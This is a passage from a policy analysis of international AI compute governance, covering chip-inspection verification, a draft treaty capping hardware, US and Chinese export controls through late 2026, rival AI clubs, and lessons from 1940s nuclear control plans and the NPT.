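If each inspected chip has a chance e of revealing the run, the probability of missing it after inspecting n chips is (1 − e)ⁿ. A 90% chance of catching it requires about 19,000 inspections a month, or 230,000 a year. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could monitor the whole world. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had 280 inspectors in 2021. A threshold of 10²⁶ would require a tenth as many inspectors, and 10²⁴ ten times as many.

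The cost of inspectors is therefore not a serious obstacle. Governments would have the harder task of making chip owners install the logging software and either admit inspectors or send selected chips to a neutral site. Many chips that companies had already bought by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Sampling also works only for chips that inspectors know about.

Baker and colleagues would not depend on any single method. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could provide separate evidence:

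- **On the chip:** built-in security features that record what it does.
- **Beside the chip:** devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use.
- **Among people:** whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

States could start with the methods that rely on people, since these need little new technology. They would have to protect whistleblowers from punishment, perhaps by their own government, and let foreigners question engineers. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical layers are less ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

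Harack and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, similarly conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. States can already verify agreements to pool AI resources, and also agreements to share chips if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. Rules that grant access to computing power are therefore much easier to verify than rules that limit it, so doubts about verification are a poor reason to refuse access rules.

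### A draft treaty with hardware caps

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much stricter rules than any in force:

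- **Training.** States would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Hardware.** Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. States would have 120 days to list these clusters and move them there.
- **Production.** Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and a council could cap how many the world makes each year.
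- **Research.** States would ban work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

Companies could keep their chips and continue to run existing models. But if inspectors could not confirm what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The limit on hardware helps enforce the ban on large training runs. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s, running at half its theoretical 8-bit speed, would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins.

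The ban is severe, since between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so they chose a low computing limit to leave a margin for error.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents makes their treaty hard to check. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with about 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. To enforce the limit, each government would have to search its own territory using sales records, compulsory reporting and police powers. This works if the government wants to comply, but if it is cheating, foreign inspectors would have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and the right to demand inspections of suspicious sites.

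Under the treaty, the United States and China would answer mainly to each other, because they would be the only initial members of its executive council and each would have a veto. Other countries would accept inspection and limits from a council on which they had no seat. This suits two powers that prefer to negotiate directly, but it conflicts with China's stated objection to small groups making the rules.

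Other proposals set the limit much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several, with bans starting at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would apply at 10²⁵ FLOP.

A 90-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 320,000 H100s and 450 megawatts, which would be extremely hard to hide. States could therefore agree on a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP that would be fairly easy to check. It would still constrain the largest developers, since Colossus, as it was in March 2025, could reach that level in about 145 days at 40% of its maximum speed. However, it would allow many of the models that worry Scher and colleagues.

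### Protecting secrets and trusting the equipment

Inspections that reveal what a chip has computed could also expose secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says a verification scheme may be reasonable for road traffic data but impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

Harack and colleagues propose to solve this with cryptography. For each piece of work, a data centre would produce a "commitment", a short string that doesn't reveal the data but can be used later to check that it hasn't been changed. The owner would later supply the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the string, carry out the agreed tests and release only the result, such as whether a run stayed below the limit.

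This would protect secrets well if it worked, but the design is still at the research stage. Harack and colleagues want more work on how it would resist the most sophisticated cyberattacks, and a state that relied on it would be risking its most valuable models. A simpler response is to check less, since inspectors who only count chips do not need to see any code or data. Scher and colleagues would also allow less intrusive methods at military and intelligence sites, although that could make those sites the best places to cheat.

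Both sides would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. China has good reason to suspect logging software on an American company's chip, and the United States would be just as suspicious of software on Huawei's chips. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

They therefore see more promise in separate devices outside the chip. These can use older and simpler components, which the two sides could inspect or even make together. Engineers might be able to design and install them after several months of focused work, while new chip features would take years to spread. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines one such device, which would record the traffic in and out of a cluster for later checking.

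A power meter is simpler still. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a meter outside the operator's control could detect at least 96% of large training runs if the operator did not try to hide them. Training produces a regular rhythm in power use because the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. When the operator used the most effective disguise, the meter still detected training at least 87% of the time over a day. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

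A meter is much worse at measuring how much computation took place. Kimpson and colleagues tested this on real chips in their other 2026 paper. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's full capacity in its declared number format. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the most that could be hidden fell to about 6% of capacity. Meters can therefore help flag possible violations, but checking a FLOP limit also requires the operator's cooperation.

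### Falling thresholds and finished models

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the power needed for a 90-day run on H100s would fall from 45 megawatts to 5. Even without better chips, a training site that is easy to find today would then be hard to find.

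States could lower the threshold as this happens, but each reduction would bring more sites, and eventually ordinary computers, under the rule. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. That restriction would be even harder to check than a limit on hardware, because an idea may leave no physical trace. They suggest using interviews and whistleblowers, and believe at most tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that inspectors could review the methods used in declared training runs, but this would not stop progress in secret data centres.

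Shavit's less ambitious answer is for inspectors to keep watching the largest training runs and accept that the abilities of older models will spread. This works if the most worrying models are always those near the frontier, and if these continue to need the most compute. It gives society time to adapt, but it does not permanently stop people from building dangerous models.

Someone who has a finished model can copy it undetected and use it to cause harm without training it further. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. In 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. A year later, Amodei warned that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which makes that assumption much weaker.

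The methods that check training can also partly check how models are used. Network devices and neutral data centres could, in principle, show which model a cluster was running and whether it had passed agreed safety tests. A cap on hardware would limit how many copies of a model can run, but not what those copies are used for.

### Technical doubt and political will

Doubt about whether compliance can be checked is a good reason to refuse some rules. No government could be confident today that a rival was obeying a ban set at 10²⁴ FLOP, or that it was using its models only for approved purposes. A state that fears permanent defeat would want near-certainty before it held back, and no existing method provides that.

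The same doubt does not explain why governments have refused more modest rules. The United States and China could exchange lists of their largest data centres, and each could check the other's list against its own satellite images. They could also report how many advanced chips their companies make and buy. Each country would learn little about the other's models from these measures, and neither would have to admit inspectors.

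Closing the remaining technical gaps also depends partly on political will. Harack and colleagues warn that without it most AI computation will remain unverifiable, and their five years begin only when governments make a serious effort. Delay makes the problem worse, because thresholds fall and chips spread while the tools are missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build, and that AI is advancing too quickly to wait that long.

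Better monitoring tools could in turn create some of the missing political will by giving governments reason to trust one another. The tools do not have to be perfect, because a 90% chance of detection may deter a state from cheating if it expects a quick and severe response. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how other states would respond, which is a political question that monitoring devices cannot settle.

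The main obstacle to a disclosure rule for the largest sites is a lack of political will. A strict cap faces serious political and technical obstacles. Solving the technical problem of verification would probably do more to change China's position than that of the United States, because Washington objects to outside control in principle.

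## Export controls and supplier clubs as substitutes for a common rule

Governments regulate AI hardware, but they have no common rule for it. The latest US rule on who may buy or rent advanced chips is 132 pages long. China controls who can buy many of the minerals chipmakers need, and the Netherlands and Japan control who can buy some of the most important chipmaking machines. One government or a small group of them wrote each of these rules, and the rules mostly restrict other countries.

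### US controls from 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains that the aim was to restrict both China's access to advanced chips and its ability to produce them.

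The first version of the US controls applied only to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions with slower connections for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek trained the model underlying r1 on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* with a test based on calculating power. BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. It confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

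In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published a worldwide scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Favoured:** the United States and 18 allies and partners, which could buy chips almost freely.
- **Capped:** most of the world, where each country had a limit of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, with some exceptions.
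- **Prohibited:** China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

The scheme also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that an approved company from a favoured country could build data centres almost anywhere outside the prohibited group, and its chips did not count towards the host country's cap. A capped country could therefore host a large amount of hardware, as long as an American or allied company owned it.

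The United States has come closer than any other government to setting a worldwide limit on AI computing power. Its scheme was not multilateral, because it wrote the rules alone and the capped countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel, had no vote. In May 2025, after protests from industry and US partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

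### Licensed sales to China

The Trump administration has allowed some sales to China on commercial terms. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips in return for licences. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing policy for chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

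The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, cap a product's shipments to China and Macau at half its shipments to American customers. The cap guarantees the United States at least twice as many new units of each licensed chip as China, which cannot buy the newest chips at all. Buyers must also screen their customers so that nobody on an American blacklist can use the chips remotely.

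Even these sales have stopped for now. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported Nvidia's decision on 18 November, the day before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### The rule in force since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its current rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. That is unusual for a Commerce Department rule, and is consistent with the divisions within the administration that Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes.

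The main change concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the data centre is, including when the data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

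The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes:

H100: 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP, so 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

A data centre can therefore rent the equivalent of about 750 H100s to Chinese companies without this licence. At 40% of their theoretical speed, these chips would take more than a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. But DeepSeek trained the model underlying r1 with only about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 750 similar chips could supply in about five months. The threshold would hinder small, efficient developers much less than those training the largest models.

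The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers file reports. BIS warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The news site AIAIAI.FYI reports in *SemiAnalysis* (2026) that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared.

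President Trump may want to go further. On 20 November he said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", but he gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials (Mercer, 2026, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*). A general ban would contradict his administration's programme to export complete packages of AI technology.

### Bills on chip location

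Congress is considering three bills that would put much of this policy into law:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way to check whether exported chips have ended up somewhere they should not be.
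- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those made by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle to adding the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Five days later the House text included all three, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the bill within days (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). None of the three was law at that point.

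The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to choose between inspections and signals from the chip, so it doesn't require every chip to report its location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which may give owners time to move chips before an inspector arrives. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism is sound because surprise inspections would be much harder to evade.

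A location signal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip uses a secret key to prove that the reply is its own. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. The owner cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so the main ways to cheat are to extract the key or tamper with the chip. A slow reply proves little, since the owner may have delayed it or the network may be busy. Even a signal that worked perfectly would not show who was using the chip remotely.

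The US semiconductor industry's association called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing. Nvidia later announced, on 30 November, that foreign companies that rent out its chips must install software that can track the chips for US government audits.

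### China's countermeasures

China has built up its own export controls, mainly on minerals. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and optical equipment. In December 2024, a day after the United States expanded its chip controls, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, this time in response to American tariffs.

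China announced much broader measures in October 2025. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export some products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value. The United States had long used a similar method, requiring licences for chips that foreign factories make with American technology. China's announcement came less than two weeks after BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it.

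After Trump and Xi met that month, China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). So the two countries can trade one control for another without accepting a common rule, but each still has the power to threaten the other again.

China also restricts what its own companies buy. In 2025 its officials discouraged purchases of chips Nvidia had designed for China, and reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. These policies create a market for Huawei and make American export licences less valuable. They also make it harder to tell how much the American controls are holding China back, because China is refusing some chips it could buy.

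The Chinese government presents its policy as defensive. In July 2026 it denounced the three congressional bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 17 November its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures against the new remote-access rule (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*). But China's mineral controls, like the American rules, also affect countries outside the dispute.

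### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement has not filled the gap

Producing states already have a forum for coordinating sales of sensitive technology, the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Russia, but not China. Members agree on a list of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, and each applies the list through its own laws.

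Changing the list requires consensus, so any member can block a new entry. Many other members have been trying to stop Russia from buying advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Russia is unlikely to agree to tighter chip controls. The consensus requirement also makes it hard to expel Russia.

Even if every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, agreed to list AI chips, each government could still decide for itself whether to license a sale to China. The arrangement's founding document also states that it is not directed against any state or group of states, while the United States designed its chip controls with China in mind. During the Cold War, Wassenaar's predecessor, COCOM, let its members veto one another's sales to the Soviet bloc. They accepted this because they had a common adversary, but Wassenaar's members do not agree that China is one.

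Governments have therefore worked around Wassenaar. In January 2023 the United States reached an informal understanding with Japan and the Netherlands, and both countries adopted controls on chipmaking machines later that year. The understanding is the closest thing to a supplier club for AI hardware, though it has no published guidelines like those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Its members also differ in how much they want to restrict. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so it has far more to lose from stricter controls than most American politicians do. The MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Such pressure might produce a common policy sooner than negotiation would, but governments that adopt it reluctantly have less reason to enforce it.

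### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Two newer clubs cover more of the AI economy. The United States launched one of them, Pax Silica, in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its signatories agreed to work together on investment, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom were among the first to join, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026.

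China's organisation, WAICO, has a more formal structure. The agreement that 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

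Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the agreement's broad aims as international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The article mentions no duty to share, limit or report hardware.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Members | Mostly US allies and partners, several of them major suppliers | At least 34 signatories, mostly in Asia and Africa |
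| Instrument | Non-binding declaration | Treaty that creates an organisation based in Shanghai |
| Obligations | General promises to cooperate and protect technology | General aims, with no hardware duties in Xinhua's account |
| Offer on compute | Investment and partnerships, with no guaranteed supply | No announced pledge of chips or computing time |

Pax Silica has more power over compute than WAICO because its members include several of the main producers of chips, memory and chipmaking machines. They could easily turn the declaration into a supplier club by coordinating their export licences. Most WAICO members have little AI hardware, and China cannot supply them with many advanced chips because Huawei makes so few. WAICO is therefore better placed to offer training, open models and common standards than chips.

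One advantage of WAICO's treaty is that it creates an organisation with its own staff and regular meetings, which could later adopt rules on compute, whereas members of Pax Silica can ignore the declaration without breaking any law. WAICO also describes its purpose as global governance, so it may be easier to open to all countries. But it would have to attract the United States, which has urged its partners to reject the idea of governing AI through such bodies.

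Joining a club has not protected countries from US export controls. The five countries on the November licence list include Singapore, an original signatory of Pax Silica, and Brazil and Indonesia, which helped found WAICO. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar also need licences for advanced chips. American officials evidently trust their own checks on buyers more than a partner's membership of Pax Silica.

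### Do controls keep hardware countable?

Some supporters of export controls argue that the controls prepare the way for a treaty. A government can verify a limit on hardware only if it knows roughly where the chips are, and licences create records of who bought them and where they went. Location checks after the sale would add to those records. A House Rules Committee draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that better security could allow looser controls and larger shipments to partners.

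Rapid growth strengthens this argument. If sales of computing power keep doubling every nine months, they will grow sixteenfold in three years. Chips sold before tracking began would then make up only about 6% of all computing power sold by that time. If inspectors could track nearly all the new chips, they would not need to find every old one.

So far, though, the controls have given Chinese buyers a reason to hide what they have. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the hardware smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of China's estimated total. Without controls, companies could have bought the same chips openly, and ordinary business records would have shown where many of them went. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips under a future treaty could be admitting to breaking American law, so negotiators might have to offer an amnesty.

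The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips, shows how slowly officials can follow up existing records with checks. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 after finding signs that chips might have gone elsewhere, but its agents did not visit Megaspeed until June 2025. The Justice Department then took over the case, which is still unresolved, and has not alleged any wrongdoing by Nvidia.

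The new remote-access rule could make it harder to count the chips Chinese developers use. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the cloud provider knows how many the company uses, and Malaysian or American investigators may be able to obtain the records. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the rule by training more of their models inside China, where outsiders have much less access to such records.

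Export controls also produce information only about exports. A treaty would need comparable figures for the United States, but American export licences do not cover the chips that American companies buy at home. One government holds the records, and it may not want to show them to its rival. The claim is therefore more convincing about what controls could do, if new chips had built-in tracking and governments agreed to share data, than about what they have done since 2022.

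### Do controls convince China that rules are weapons?

Critics fear that the controls make a treaty impossible, because China will see any rule on hardware as another attempt to hold it back. BIS openly states that the November rule will "undermine the ability" of companies from countries such as China to train advanced models on American chips. The January 2026 ratio has a similar effect, since it keeps China behind in each chip it is allowed to buy.

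This distrust has already affected verification. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in a chip sold to China, citing American proposals for location tracking. Tracking could help inspectors count chips, but it had become a reason for China to avoid buying them. If Congress requires tracking as part of an export ban, Beijing will probably be more suspicious of it in a treaty.

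However, China wanted chip independence before the controls began. In 2014, eight years before the first major AI chip controls, its government set a goal of leading the world in every part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. China might have kept inspectors out and supported its own chipmakers even without the controls, although they gave it a much more urgent reason to do both.

US export controls have not stopped China from negotiating. China accepted an AI incident channel while the controls were in force, and Xi met Trump on the day the remote-access rule took effect. The exchange of suspensions in 2025 also shows that Beijing will give up one of its own measures if Washington does the same. An agreement on hardware therefore cannot be ruled out, but it will probably require the United States to negotiate over its export controls, which it refused to do in September 2026.

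Frequent policy changes make such a bargain harder. In just over four years, the United States has introduced controls, tightened them, announced and abandoned a worldwide scheme, allowed some sales and then restricted remote access. China could reasonably doubt that a promise to relax the controls would outlast the president who made it.

The bills before Congress could reduce this uncertainty, since a president cannot drop a statutory ban as easily as a Commerce Department rule. But for at least the first 18 months, the president would be unable to offer China the newest chips in return for a limit or inspections unless Congress changed the law.

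## The nuclear precedent

The United States has bargained before over a technology it dominated. In 1946 it was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if other countries first accepted international control of atomic energy. The offer failed within a year. States later agreed on narrower nuclear rules, some of which are still in force. People who want rules on AI hardware often take these narrower rules as a model.

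### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission. To prepare the American position, the State Department turned to five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected the obvious solution of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban.

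The consultants objected that countries would want uranium and reactors for electricity as well as for bombs, so inspectors at a national plant would have to work out what its owner intended. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the refineries and every plant able to make bomb material. Countries and companies could still operate safer facilities, such as research reactors, with a licence and leased fuel.

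Any other uranium mine would then be illegal, whatever its purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presents this as one of the plan's great advantages, because an inspector would only have to find a forbidden mine, without proving why someone had dug it. Scher and colleagues use the same idea in their draft AI treaty, which makes an unmonitored cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents a violation no matter what it is computing.

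The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If the system collapsed and each government seized the plants in its own territory, no state would gain a decisive advantage. Few people have suggested international ownership on this scale for AI, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, includes a 2024 proposal to revive the idea.

The plan relied partly on an unproven technique called denaturing. The consultants hoped that adding another isotope to reactor fuel would make the fuel useless for bombs unless someone made a major technical effort to remove the isotope. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, which never worked as hoped. Some AI proposals take a similar risk by relying on tamper-proof chips that engineers have not yet built.

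The consultants admitted that their plan would end the American monopoly sooner. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the opening talks could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. To limit the risk, the United States would release its knowledge in stages, with how to build the bomb last. It would also decide for itself when to stop making bombs.

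### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch changed it considerably first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes his version as more hawkish and friendlier to business. On 14 June 1946, he told the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

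Baruch left mining and refining to private industry. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to bar the Security Council's permanent members from using their veto on atomic matters. The original plan had depended more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which proposed to ban atomic weapons immediately. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would have six months to pass laws against violations. Each government would punish offenders within its own borders, and the veto would remain.

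| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them, but companies mine and refine | States keep them |
| Response to violations | Early warning, so that other states can react | Swift punishment without a veto | National courts, with the veto intact |
| First step | The Authority takes over raw materials | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
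| End of the American bombs | At a later stage, with no date | At a later stage, with no date | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, and several Americans thought this focus was a mistake. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if the control system collapsed, cooperation at the UN would collapse with it, and the veto would hardly matter. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, argued that if any country broke the treaty, the other members would be free to respond as they liked, even by going to war. But Baruch had told the public that the issue was vital, so he had little room to compromise.

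### Controls first or disarmament first

The more serious disagreement was over the order of steps. The United States wanted working controls before it gave up any bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

Each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and its scientific progress first, and the United States could then withdraw having given up very little. Wallace complained that Washington was asking Moscow to show its only two cards before Washington decided whether to keep playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its whole arsenal within three months, while the Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy and could continue its secret programme.

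Smaller steps might have reduced the risk. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, had proposed sharing basic research first, then exchanging information under inspection, and finally converting the bombs to peaceful uses. But under any sequence of steps, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets.

On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report included a ban on atomic weapons only as part of a full control treaty, while Gromyko still wanted a separate ban as soon as possible, according to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the Soviet abstention was enough to defeat it.

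Better sequencing would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it had more than enough reasons to fail. Stalin was determined to have a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors, and by mid-1946 the Americans were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Many American officials also expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

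A negotiation over AI chips could run into the same problem. If China had to declare its hardware first, including smuggled chips, the United States would learn what it most wants to know before relaxing any export controls. If the United States had to lift its controls first, China could build up its stock before inspections began. But the two countries would have more to exchange than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, because neither has a monopoly. Both could freeze some construction or disclose some sites at the same time.

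### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. An international agency would help countries use nuclear technology for energy, medicine and farming, and would check that they did not use this help to make weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It can report violations to the Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone, and it does not own the world's uranium.

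The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) gave the agency a much larger task. States began signing it in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Nearly every country belongs, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty recognises only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Five of its articles contain the main exchange:

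- **Article I:** nuclear-weapon states will not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them.
- **Article II:** all other members will not make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- **Article III:** those members will accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on their nuclear material.
- **Article IV:** every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those able to help others should do so.
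- **Article VI:** every member will negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

The NPT combines an access rule with limit and disclosure rules, but the limits are unequal. Most members agreed not to have nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear-weapon states promised only to negotiate about theirs, with no deadline. These five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to the IAEA, but they don't have to admit inspectors to their weapons programmes.

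Other countries had good reasons to accept this. Most could not have built a bomb soon, many feared that a neighbour would, and some had an American promise of protection. But dissatisfaction with Article VI has grown because the nuclear powers have kept their weapons for more than half a century.

The treaty's 2026 review conference was another disappointment. After four weeks of talks in New York, conference president Do Hung Viet announced on 22 May that there was no consensus on an eight-page final document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran rejected that sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

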